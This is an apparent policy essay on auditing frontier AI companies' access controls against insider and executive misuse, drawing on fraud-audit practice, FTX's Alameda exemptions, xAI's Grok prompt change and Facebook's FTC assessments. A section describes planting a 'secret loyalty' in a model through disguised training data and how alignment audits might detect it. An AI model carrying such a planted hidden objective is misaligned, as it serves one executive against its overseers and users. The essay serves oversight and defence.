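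Companies often keep a powerful emergency account so that engineers can get in if the approval system fails during an outage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes automatically disabling such accounts after a set period. An auditor would be reassured by five uses in a year if each matched an incident. If somebody used the account every Friday, it would be a routine way into the system with fewer controls.

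When people leave, the company has to cancel their API keys as well as their accounts. An API key lets software use a model without anyone logging in, and it can keep working after its owner has gone. The August report describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't found the problem. The company learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

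People who change jobs within the company are harder to check than people who leave, because their accounts stay open. A researcher who moves to the sales team may keep permissions that nobody would now grant them. The auditor needs the list of internal moves from payroll, since the access system may have no record of them.

### Where existing guidance leaves executives out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 adds state-backed operations, and level 5 adds those of higher priority to the state. The levels are useful for assessing controls on weights, but they concern theft, and much insider misuse involves no theft. They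 also rank attackers by resources and skill, whereas a chief executive's advantage is that employees follow orders. A company that has reached level 3 may therefore still lack controls that bind its leaders.

The NIST catalogue is much more detailed. It covers separating duties, requiring two people to approve an action, logging privileged actions, and protecting logs from the people whose actions they record. These controls sort people by their permissions on the system, so an executive with no unusual permissions looks like any other user, even if the administrator who holds those permissions will do whatever the executive asks. The catalogue also leaves many details, such as deadlines, to each organisation.

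The Cloud Security Alliance's chapters on audit and application security treat leaders as people who approve policies, and tell auditors to look for formal sign-off from, for example, the chief technology officer or chief risk officer. Sign-off is reasonable evidence that leaders know about a policy, but not that they follow it. The guidelines also tell auditors to confirm that independent assessments cover the environments where companies train their models. This would address a common limit of SOC 2 reports, which often cover only a company's products.

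Delaney and colleagues ask for numbers of "employees and contractors" and don't single out executives. Their other indicators include background checks for high-risk roles, the number of people the company has flagged as a concern, and penetration tests in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service. All of these are worth having, but the count of flagged people may miss executives, because a security team is unlikely to flag the person who sets its budget.

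An auditor can fill much of this gap with little work. A company with thousands of staff might have a dozen top executives, and perhaps as many assistants and engineers who act for them. The auditor can test all of their accounts against every control in the table and report the results separately. A sample drawn from all 2,000 staff at the invented company would probably include none of the dozen executives.

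### What companies say about their own defences

Anthropic has admitted that its ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, a group that is broader than it sounds. Anthropic's February report defines it to include any insider who has standing access to the systems that handle model weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition is based on access, not skill, it may cover a large part of the technical staff. Elsewhere, the same report lists "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", as if these were different groups. An auditor would have to settle which reading applies before counting anything.

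The exclusion also applies to both of the standard's aims, resisting persistent misuse and preventing theft of the weights. So a company could meet ASL-3 in full, and an auditor could confirm it, without either claiming that the controls would stop the people with the most access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in the same month, includes recommendations for the whole industry. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that one of these is security against insiders up to and including the chief executive, with RAND's level 4 as the reference point. If so, the policy is unusually direct about insider threats, but the recommendation doesn't describe what Anthropic itself has achieved. According to thezvi, the security of Anthropic's model weights was still at ASL-3 in August.

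In the August report, Anthropic says it wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI models search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". It plans to finish this by the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research. thezvi judges that the company is not close to finishing. After finding the gap on its contractor platforms, Anthropic also said that other, similar problems it didn't know about had become more likely, which is a good reason for an outside auditor to look for them.

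OpenAI has a stricter written requirement. Its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says safeguards need to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", but that doesn't show that they do. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. This doesn't mean that rivals have better controls, because they may not have looked for such gaps.

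### Why a clean access audit does not rule out a secret loyalty

Suppose an engineer at the invented company is cleared to prepare training data. The engineer adds a few thousand examples that teach the next model to favour a particular executive, worded to look like ordinary material on business etiquette. A colleague reviews and approves the change, and the log records everything. The model ends up with a secret loyalty even though every control in the table has worked.

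Someone could also have planted the loyalty in last year's model, before the audit period began. If that model wrote part of this year's training data, it may have passed the loyalty on. An access auditor examines who did what during the audit period and has no reason to study the model itself.

An alignment audit, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. They want auditors to have comprehensive access to the model's internal workings and its training data. Ideally the auditors would also get the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to both, and logs of what researchers did on their own machines. Planting a sophisticated loyalty may take very specific techniques, and these are much easier to spot in the code and data than in the finished model's answers.

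Access audits and alignment audits can support each other. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing development between teams, so that the people who write the rules for a model's behaviour don't also produce the training data or run the training. An access auditor can check that no single account has permissions at every stage. An alignment auditor can also use the access log to decide whose changes to examine first.

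The access audit and the alignment audit need to cover the same model. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file, straight after training and keeping it in several safe places. Any change to the weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint. If the alignment auditor records the fingerprint of the model under study, the access auditor can later confirm that the company is running that model unaltered. A fingerprint can't reveal anything planted in the weights before it was taken. Every legitimate update also produces a new fingerprint, so the company would have to decide which updates call for a new alignment audit.

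Some companies' alignment assessments don't look for secret loyalties. Anthropic's August report argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, so it analyzes only misalignment that arises naturally. thezvi guesses that the conclusion is right but doubts parts of the argument. One objection is that somebody might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much greater harm than intended. A finding of "low risk" in such an assessment doesn't mean that anybody has searched thoroughly for a loyalty to the company's leaders.

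An alignment audit is also harder to turn into an opinion. Two auditors can test "every session ran under a cleared account" in the same way, but nobody has a method that would reliably find every secret loyalty in a model. That makes "the model has no secret loyalties" hard to verify, like "insiders cannot misuse the model". For now, alignment auditors could more honestly report the access they had, the methods they tried and what they found, much as accountants do when they carry out agreed procedures without giving an opinion.

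## Management override and why audits rarely catch it

The people who run a company can tell staff to set a control aside for an afternoon, and the control may pass every test the next morning. COSO, a committee of US accounting and finance bodies that publishes a widely used framework for internal control, calls this management override when the reason is illegitimate, either personal gain or a wish to make the company's performance or compliance look better. COSO accepts that override can happen even in an effective system of controls.

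It is hard to judge an override at an AI company by its purpose. An executive who uses a helpful-only model off the record may sincerely believe that it serves the company's mission, and an auditor has no good way to settle the question. Attestation criteria would work better if they ignored motive and required the company to disclose every occasion on which a senior person set a control aside. The company would even have to disclose that the chief executive suspended an approval rule during an outage, and give the reason.

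### Five ways a control can fail

Suppose that the executive at the invented company might or might not have the standing exemption. Users could then escape the controls on the helpful-only model in any of these ways:

| Failure | At the invented company | Where an auditor might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Never installed | The company keeps no log of sessions with the model | Nobody can produce a log |
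| Installed but not operated | The log runs, but the employee who should review it stopped in March | The reviewer's notes end in March |
| Standing exemption | A line in the access software excuses the executive's account | The software's configuration |
| Collusion | A researcher and the manager who approves sessions agree on a false research purpose | Perhaps nowhere, because the records agree with each other |
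| Management override | The executive has no exemption, but tells an administrator to switch the log off on Saturday afternoon and on again that evening | A gap in the log, the administrator's commands, or the administrator |

A standing exemption may begin as a management override, if an executive ordered an engineer to write it. The executive then doesn't need to ask anyone again, but the exemption stays in the code, where an auditor can read it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had code of this kind. A one-time order to bypass a control leaves the configuration unchanged, so an auditor won't find evidence of it there.

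Override and collusion can also look alike, since both may take two people. In collusion, the researcher and the manager both want the secret kept, but the administrator who obeys an override order on Saturday may gain nothing and may resent the order, which makes the administrator a possible witness.

### What auditors already do about override, and the AI equivalents

Financial auditors have to plan for override in every audit. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, requires them to keep in mind that fraud is possible, whatever they believe about management's honesty, and sets three procedures specifically for override. AU-C 240, the AICPA's counterpart for audits outside the PCAOB's remit, also treats the risk as present in every company. The British approach does the same, and *Management override*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, describes managers as uniquely placed to commit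 or conceal fraud.

One procedure is to test journal entries, the individual lines that staff record in a company's books. Managers who falsify accounts often do it through entries outside the normal routine. Under AS 2401, an entry may be suspicious if it is made to a seldom-used account, comes from somebody who doesn't usually make entries, or appears at the end of the period with little explanation. The auditor also asks the staff who process entries whether they have seen anything unusual.

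At an AI company, the closest equivalent is a privileged change, such as granting access, editing the logging settings or using an emergency account. Most of the same warning signs apply. An auditor would look for an administrator's account used again after months of inactivity, a permission that lasted two hours, or a change whose only stated reason is that an executive asked for it.

If the invented company makes 4,000 such changes a year, the Saturday order accounts for two of them, one to switch the log off and one to switch it back on. A small random sample would probably miss both. But perhaps 90 of the 4,000 affect logging or are requested by a senior person, and an auditor could read all 90.

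The selection works only if the list of changes is complete, and financial auditors often don't check that it is. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) lists failings that PCAOB staff commonly find. Some auditors don't test whether they have all the journal entries. Others define what would make an entry suspicious and then test none of the entries that fit. At an AI company, the list has to come from a system that the administrator cannot edit.

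Under AS 2401, auditors also review management's estimates for bias. They compare last year's estimates, such as how much of a debt a customer would repay, with what happened. An AI company makes comparable judgments when it decides how dangerous a model is, which versions count as helpful-only, and whether an incident was misuse or authorised research.

Suppose the invented company got six such judgments wrong last year, and five of the errors led to looser controls. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would lead to looser controls about 11% of the time. That is a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't establish bias.

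The last procedure is to look for the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. The auditor reads the documents, checks whether the right people approved the deal, and considers whether it is needlessly complex or involves an undisclosed related party. The equivalent at an AI company might be to ask the purpose of a large training run that appears in no research plan, a private copy of a model for one person, or computing work routed through another company that the executive owns.

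These procedures are worth copying, but they have an advantage in financial audits that they would lack here. A manager who inflates revenue wants investors to see the higher figure, so the false number has to appear in the accounts the auditor examines. An executive who secretly uses a model to plan a cyberattack doesn't need to falsify anything that readers of the attestation will see. The only traces may be in the machines' records and in somebody's memory.

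AS 2401 states that even a properly performed audit may miss a serious fraud. Procedures that are good at finding mistakes may not work well against deception. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so, and people who collude can show the auditor false evidence that a control has been working.

### How often auditors find fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15%, management reviews 13%, and external audit about 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

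About 83% of the defrauded organisations had external audits of their financial statements, and 72% had external audits of their controls over financial reporting. But external auditors were the first to expose at most about 2.4% of the frauds at organisations with audited financial statements, a limit that assumes every fraud they exposed was at such an organisation.

Much of the low detection rate reflects what financial auditors look for. The median loss was $104,000, which would be too small to matter to investors in most large companies, and only 6% of cases involved false financial statements. The figures also leave out frauds that audits deterred and frauds that nobody has found. Auditors of access to AI models would look for misuse directly, so they could catch a larger share of it. The figures are better evidence against the common assumption that an outside auditor who visits every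 year would have noticed if something were wrong.

Senior people are harder to catch. In ACFE's cases, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. The median loss was $475,000 for owners and executives and $50,000 for employees. A fraud that runs for 23 months spans at least one year-end and usually two.

When investigators named the main weakness behind each fraud, 33% chose a lack of controls and 19% chose an override of existing controls. They chose override about as often for junior employees as for executives, so they were using the word more broadly than accountants do in "management override." An AI company should still expect missing controls to be a common problem, and an auditor can find these gaps fairly easily.

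The evidence on who was involved is more direct for frauds in published accounts. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study sponsored by COSO, covers all 347 cases from 1998 to 2007 in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a public company had committed such a fraud. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%. The median fraud lasted two years.

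These are allegations, and the SEC may prefer to pursue cases against prominent people. Most of the frauds also predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on internal control. But selection can't easily explain a figure as high as 89%. The figure is a problem for attestation because in most of these cases the SEC accused the people whose written assertion an auditor would start from.

In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) tested whether the later rules fixed this. They took companies that had later corrected their accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls, then checked whether the companies' internal-control reports had mentioned those weaknesses at the time. Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness. The rest, along with their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective, and the share that disclosed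 a weakness fell over the years.

Rice and Weber also found that disclosure was less likely at larger companies, at companies that needed outside capital, and at those that paid their auditor more for non-audit work. Frontier AI companies at least need outside capital. Disclosure was more likely where auditors had put in more effort, which suggests that a bigger audit budget would help. The sample contains only companies whose weaknesses led to corrected accounts, so the 32.4% figure may not hold for other companies. Not all of these weaknesses were overrides, either, since many people simply overlook a bad control.

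The same researchers, with Biyu Wu, also studied 659 companies that had corrected their accounts between late 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) found that penalties were more likely for the companies that had reported weaknesses than for those that had not. According to the American Accounting Association, this held even among cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. One explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim that they didn't know about it. Anyone who designs penalties for AI companies should make sure that a company fares worse for falsely reporting that its controls are sound than for truthfully disclosing weaknesses.

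### The change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025 xAI reported that someone had circumvented its review process for changes to the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok had begun inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

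By xAI's account, the control existed and failed, but the account doesn't establish how it failed. xAI disclosed neither the person's identity nor the method, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to those involved. A junior engineer might have had permission to edit the live prompt directly, two colleagues might have approved each other's work, or a senior person might have ordered the change. The last would be management override, but xAI's statement gives no evidence of it. xAI also investigated itself, so outsiders had only its word that the change was unauthorised.

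The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, a few months earlier. Either the company did not fix the weakness after the first incident, or the second person found another way to make an unauthorised change.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports. Publication is useful only if the published prompt is the one running, which an auditor could check. The auditor could also test the promised review by attempting a harmless change from every account that can reach the prompt, including those of the most senior people.

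### Internal audit and an independent board

The usual remedy for override is to have someone inside the company watch management and report to the board. AICPA's *Management override of internal controls* (2005), a guide for audit committees (the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and auditors), calls override the "Achilles' heel of fraud prevention" in its full title. *Tips for Tightening Fraud Controls* (2006), from the security association ASIS, blames huge losses on boards that deferred to management and were reluctant or unable to investigate overrides. It also reports that some of the largest US companies had begun instructing their audit committees to search for overrides.

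*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Internal auditors would report directly to the board and have access to information that few outsiders could get. They could examine access controls, logging and the controls on override itself. The company could employ a chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists as needed, which would limit how many people see sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues expect this kind of audit to cost less and go out of date more slowly than testing the models' own behaviour.

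At the invented company, the access software could report every change to the logging settings directly to the head of internal audit, whom only a committee of outside directors could dismiss. The administrator who received the Saturday order could also report it to the head of internal audit. ACFE's figures give this remedy some support, since internal auditors were first to expose about seven times as many frauds as external auditors. Internal auditors are on site all year and know which explanations make sense.

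The remedy depends on the board being independent of the executive, and a founder may control the board. A founder with most of the votes can replace the directors, who choose the committee that protects the head of internal audit. Even if all of these people are honest, they may know that the founder would win a dispute. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett on how hard it is to keep internal audit independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

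Evidence on boards gives the objection some weight. Beasley and colleagues compared the boards of companies accused of fraud with those of similar companies and found relatively few differences, some of them the opposite of what one might expect. In ACFE's data, organisations with an independent audit committee had median losses 20% lower than those without, one of the smallest differences among the 18 controls surveyed. Surprise audits were associated with losses 50% lower. These are correlations, and a committee that is independent on paper may not be independent in practice. Neither result therefore shows that a truly independent committee would fail.

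If the executive can remove the committee, an outside auditor should give its assurances about as much weight as the executive's own.

The same problem arises when the auditor reports what it finds. Under AS 2401, auditors should report fraud by senior management directly to the audit committee, but a founder who controls the committee would soon hear about it. For public companies, the law also requires auditors to disclose possible fraud to the SEC under certain conditions. An auditor of an AI company's access controls would need a comparable right, by law or contract, to take evidence against a controlling founder to a regulator without the company's consent.

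## FTX's code exemptions for Alameda and the auditors who missed them

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held its customers' money while they traded. Its software had an automatic control on risky borrowing, but the code exempted one customer, a trading firm called Alameda Research. Sam Bankman-Fried was the majority owner of both companies and ran both as chief executive until October 2021. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after customers asked for their money back and billions of dollars were missing.

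The evidence varies in strength. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, described the code in civil complaints, which are allegations. FTX's technology chief, Gary Wang, and Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in December 2022. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of wire fraud and several conspiracies. The verdict establishes the fraud, but a jury doesn't rule on every detail in a regulator's complaint. Trial testimony is better evidence of who ordered a line of code, because witnesses speak under oath and face cross-examination. FTX's auditors settled the SEC's claims without admitting or denying them, so no trial tested those claims.

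### What the software did for everyone else

FTX's customers could borrow to make larger trades if they kept enough collateral in their accounts. FTX told the CFTC that its software, which Bankman-Fried called the "risk engine", recalculated each customer's position every 30 seconds. If the collateral fell below the required level, the software sold the customer's assets until the account met the requirement again. This was supposed to stop one customer's losses from falling on the others.

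The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Ellison and Wang describes three exemptions that only Alameda had:

- Its balance could go below zero. Engineers wrote the code for this in about August 2019 and updated it in about May 2020, after which Alameda needed no collateral for the debt.
- It had a credit line, which was the amount by which its balance could be negative. Engineers raised the limit repeatedly.
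- From about May 2020, the software did not liquidate its account, however little collateral remained.

Alameda's borrowing limit eventually reached about $65 billion, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. By FTX's own figures, its exchanges held about $15 billion of assets in 2021. Alameda could therefore borrow more than four times that amount, so its borrowing was effectively unlimited.

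The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried ordered all three exemptions and that Wang and other engineers wrote them. The CFTC adds that Singh created the original "allow negative" function in 2019, and it believes other executives later applied it to Alameda. In August 2020, Singh wrote an alert that would go off whenever the software would otherwise have liquidated Alameda, so Alameda could move assets into the account. He told Wang, who replied that this was unlikely to happen.

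Some of the special access had a business purpose. Alameda was FTX's main market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other customers can always trade. It sometimes sold customers coins that it didn't yet own, which an ordinary account could not do. The CFTC accepts that Singh knew of business reasons for at least part of the access, and alleges that he only gradually realised it was also enabling the theft of customers' money. In 2020, an engineer could have explained the flag to an auditor in fairly good faith.

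### What customers and investors heard

FTX's terms of service promised that it would not lend out customers' digital assets. Bankman-Fried told the *Wall Street Journal* around July 2022, "There are no parties that have privileged access." Ellison told Bloomberg that Alameda got the same treatment as other market makers. The SEC alleges that she and Wang knew about the exemptions and knew that investors did not. Investors put more than $1.8 billion into FTX, and the audited accounts they received did not mention the credit line.

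FTX's internal records were misleading too. Many customers who deposited dollars had wired them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX recorded Alameda's resulting debt in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com", which was not linked to Alameda. In mid-2022, Singh moved about $8 billion of the debt to a customer account that Bankman-Fried later called "the weird Korean account". That account had no Alameda email address, but it received the permission to go negative and the exemption from liquidation along with the debt.

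### Two auditors and no opinion on controls

Prager Metis, a New York accounting firm, audited FTX Trading, the company behind the international exchange. It issued its first opinion on 30 July 2021, covering April to December 2019 and all of 2020, and its second on 2 April 2022, covering 2021. All three exemptions were in the code before the firm started work in February 2021.

Investors later sued Prager Metis and another firm, Armanino. Their *Administrative Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) alleges that the two firms issued clean reports on FTX Trading and its American affiliate, FTX US, for 2020 and 2021. Since the SEC identifies Prager Metis as FTX Trading's auditor, Armanino presumably audited FTX US. The exemptions in the regulators' complaints were on the international exchange, so they are evidence about Prager Metis's work and not Armanino's.

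Prager Metis gave opinions on FTX's financial statements, but neither the SEC nor the investors describe any opinion on internal controls by either firm. The law did not yet require one, because FTX was still a private company hoping to go public. So no auditor had given investors an opinion that the risk engine worked, though a clean opinion on the accounts could easily have left them with that impression.

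An auditor of financial statements still has to understand the controls that bear on the accounts. The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) against Prager Metis alleges that the firm didn't do this. John Ray, who had worked on Enron's bankruptcy, took over FTX when it went bankrupt and told the court within six days that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". He had full authority over the company and knew it had collapsed, so an auditor couldn't be expected to work as fast. But he also found that the most basic financial controls were missing, and an auditor doesn't need his authority to notice that.

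### The SEC's case against Prager Metis

The SEC's main allegation is that the auditors did not understand FTX's relationship with Alameda. FTX had given them documents showing that customers wired money to Alameda's bank accounts. Their audit plan did not cover whether Alameda kept that money separate from its own or how FTX matched it to customers' balances. The engagement partner, who led the audits, later said he thought customers sent their dollars directly "into the blockchain".

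FTX also told the auditors that it lent money to Alameda. The auditors recorded this in a single line and accepted that Alameda borrowed on the same terms as any small customer. According to the books, Alameda's debt to FTX rose from nothing to $1.2 billion in 2021, or about 44% of FTX's total assets. The records included two transfers of $400 million each to a bank account that Alameda controlled. The auditors relied on management's explanation and on a confirmation of the debt that Bankman-Fried signed on Alameda's behalf on 2 April 2022, the day FTX issued its accounts with the clean opinion.

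In September 2024, Prager Metis agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over its FTX audits, according to an SEC press release (2024). The SEC had charged the firm with negligence-based fraud, which doesn't require intent to deceive. The firm also agreed to hire an independent consultant and accept limits on taking new audit clients, and it settled a separate case about its independence from other clients. CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* quotes the firm's lawyer as saying that it "was a victim of the collusive fraud by management at FTX". That may well be true, since FTX's managers lied to nearly everyone, but it doesn't explain why the auditors failed to follow up on documents FTX had given them.

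The SEC disciplined the engagement partner, Francis Decker, on 8 April 2026, four years after the second opinion. *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings* (2026) found that his conduct was negligent and barred him from practising before the SEC as an accountant. He can apply for reinstatement after two years. Decker settled without admitting or denying the findings. The AICPA suspended his membership for two years from the same date, according to its notice *Decker, Francis of Old Bridge, NJ* (2026).

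The order is milder than the complaint. It finds that Decker lacked "a sufficient understanding" of FTX, while the complaint alleges that he "fundamentally did not understand" it. The order also omits the single line on Alameda's borrowing, the remark about the blockchain, and the $1.2 billion, so those details remain allegations, although the complaint reproduces some of the documents behind them.

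If the SEC is right, FTX is weak evidence about what a competent auditor would have missed, but it suggests that a company can find an auditor who won't understand it. FTX had failed to find a willing firm before it met Decker, and several Prager Metis partners had raised concerns about taking the job.

### Which procedure would have found the exemptions

An auditor with the right skills could have looked for the exemptions in several ways. Each required the auditor to know something first.

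| Procedure | What the auditor had to know | What it could have found | What could have defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | That software enforced the borrowing rule, and that code can excuse one account | The "allow negative" function and the exemptions from liquidation | FTX showing the auditor a different version from the one running |
| List every account excused from liquidation | That exemptions might exist, but not who had one | Alameda's account and, from mid-2022, the "Korean" account | Managers compiling the list themselves and leaving accounts out |
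| Compare balances with the stated rule | The rule that FTX advertised, and how to value the collateral | Accounts below the required level that the software had left alone | Inflated collateral, debt in another account, or an exemption not yet in use |
| Interview engineers | Which engineers had worked on the risk engine, and to ask about exceptions | The part of the code to examine | Engineers who lied, didn't know or were afraid to answer |

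The best first check would have been to compare Alameda's balances with FTX's liquidation rule, because this required the least technical knowledge. FTX publicly described the rule and had told the auditors that Alameda borrowed on ordinary terms. The auditors could have asked for Alameda's balance and collateral on several dates and checked whether an ordinary customer in the same position would have faced liquidation.

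The comparison could still have given the wrong result. Alameda's collateral was mostly tokens that FTX or Bankman-Fried had issued. Alameda and FTX owned most of these tokens, so selling many of them would have pushed down the price. An auditor who accepted the market price might have concluded that Alameda was well within the rule. Alameda's balance would also have omitted the dollar deposits in "fiat@ftx.com".

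A list of exempt accounts avoids both problems, because it includes every exempt account, whatever the account contains. It would also have been the best way to find the "Korean" account, which a search for Alameda's name would have missed. FTX moved the debt only after the second audit, so this would have helped in the third, which Prager Metis had begun planning in August 2022.

However, the CFTC alleges that engineers had hard-coded Alameda's exemption from liquidation in several, sometimes redundant ways. A list of exempt accounts based on one setting might therefore have been incomplete, and removing that setting might have changed nothing. The Block's *‘Hubris’, hot wallets and missing millions* (2023) reports that FTX's bankruptcy managers found the company had used both its code and its customer databases to give Alameda these privileges. An auditor who read the code might have learned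 that an account could go negative, but might have needed the database to find out which one did. The surest check would have been to run a copy of the software, put Alameda's account below the required level, and see whether the software sold anything.

The auditors met Singh, who had written the original function, by video call. Nothing the SEC describes suggests that they asked him whether any account could go below zero. He might have lied, or truthfully said that a market maker's account needed to, but either answer would have given the auditors a specific statement to check against the code.

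Few other people could have helped the auditors. The bankruptcy managers' report, as quoted by The Block, cites an FTX executive who said the company would be "done" if either Singh or Wang were hit by a bus. Employees also had reason to keep quiet. According to Fortune (2023), the same report describes a culture that punished people for raising problems. The president of FTX US had his bonus cut drastically after he objected to how Bankman-Fried and Wang ran the business. Auditors would have learned more by speaking to engineers privately and promising not to name them to management.

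### The same exemption at an AI company

The executive's standing exemption at the hypothetical AI company resembles Alameda's. Testing ordinary accounts would not reveal either exemption, and in both cases the few engineers who know about it work for someone who benefits from it.

An innocent reason can also make either exemption look acceptable. At FTX the reason was market making, and at the AI company it might be a product demonstration. An auditor should ask whether the exemption is wider than its reason requires. A market maker may need to run a limited negative balance for a short time, but not one of $65 billion. A demonstration may require turning off the clearance check for an afternoon, but not a permanent exemption from logging.

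The procedures also transfer fairly well. An AI company is easier to test in one respect, because it has far fewer staff accounts than a large exchange has customer accounts.

But the two cases differ in how the deception is discovered. FTX owed its customers the money that Alameda had spent, so the fraud could last only until enough of them wanted it back. On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw. By 7 November, FTX's executives could see that it couldn't pay everyone, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Even with that much money missing, the exemptions had stayed in place for more than three years and through two audits.

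An executive who misuses a model doesn't leave a debt of this kind. The model and its weights are still there afterwards, even if somebody has copied them, and no customer finds an account empty. If the executive uses the model to plan a cyberattack, the victim may notice the attack without connecting it to the company. A secret loyalty built into the model might show no effect for years. The misuse can also be tiny compared with Alameda's borrowing, since one session may be enough.

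At an AI company, the closest equivalent to missing money is a gap between the number of sessions the machines record and the number in the access log. But nobody outside the company is owed those sessions, so nobody will demand an explanation. An engineer could attribute a 3% gap to testing, and might usually be right.

These traces can also disappear. FTX disguised the $8 billion debt but had to keep it somewhere in its records, because customers still had to see their balances on their screens. An AI company has no such reason to keep its machines' session counts. If the invented company deletes them after 90 days, an auditor who arrives at the end of the year can compare them with the log only for the last quarter, and neither record will show the executive's sessions from the spring.

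## Privacy assessments at Facebook and Twitter

FTX's auditors gave no opinion on its controls, but the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's three times and gave a clean opinion each time. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required the assessments. It had accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2011 the company agreed to a consent order, a set of binding duties that a company accepts without a trial. Twitter came under a similar order that year. Under both orders, an outside firm examined how a technology company controlled something the public couldn't inspect, which makes them a close precedent for attestation at an AI company.

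### What the FTC ordered and what PwC did

The FTC's order against Facebook took effect in August 2012 and required the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme. Facebook also had to obtain an assessment from a qualified, objective and independent professional within 180 days, and then every other year for 20 years (FTC, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, 2011).

In letters to members of the public, the FTC (2012) called these assessments "privacy audits". In one letter, quoted in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), the FTC promised that the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information throughout each two-year period.

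PwC carried out its first assessment under the AICPA's attestation standards, which also govern SOC 2 work. According to the letter Facebook (2013) sent with the report, a team of 13 spent 15 weeks at the company's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. The controls, PwC's tests and the results fill more than 50 of the report's 79 pages.

PwC examined management's assertion that Facebook's privacy programme was effective, "based on Company-specific criteria" that Facebook's managers had written. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that by 2015 these criteria consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC described its tests as inquiry, observation, and inspection or examination. It didn't mention re-performing controls, the strongest of the four tests in AS 2201, although "examination" might have included some re-performance. Most of PwC's description of its method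 is redacted in the public copy.

Gray argues that this kind of assessment can be circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it based on that assertion. This is a little unfair to PwC, which did test the controls. Her objection to the criteria is stronger, because Google's assessments, also by PwC, covered just seven points, such as having a written privacy programme and employees who work on it. Gray quotes a security specialist who compares such certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

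Gray worked from redacted copies, so some of what she found missing may have been in the redacted passages. She had previously worked at the FTC and was by then at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google on privacy. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions part of this background. She doesn't think attestation is hopeless, and thinks a properly designed one with enough detail would look very much like an audit. If so, changing the name from "assessment" to "audit" would achieve little unless somebody other than the company also set the criteria.

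### The FTC's questions about scope

In June 2015 the FTC asked that PwC verify in detail whether its latest assessment covered each company that Facebook had recently bought. PwC replied to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded the reply to the FTC. PwC explained that it had left out affiliates that continued to operate independently, because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself. It had tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them.

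The FTC raised the subject again in 2017. This time PwC replied in two short paragraphs, confirming that Facebook's explanation was consistent with the assessment. Emails obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, show that FTC staff had doubted whether the 2015 report demonstrated how Facebook dealt with acquisitions (EPIC, 2018).

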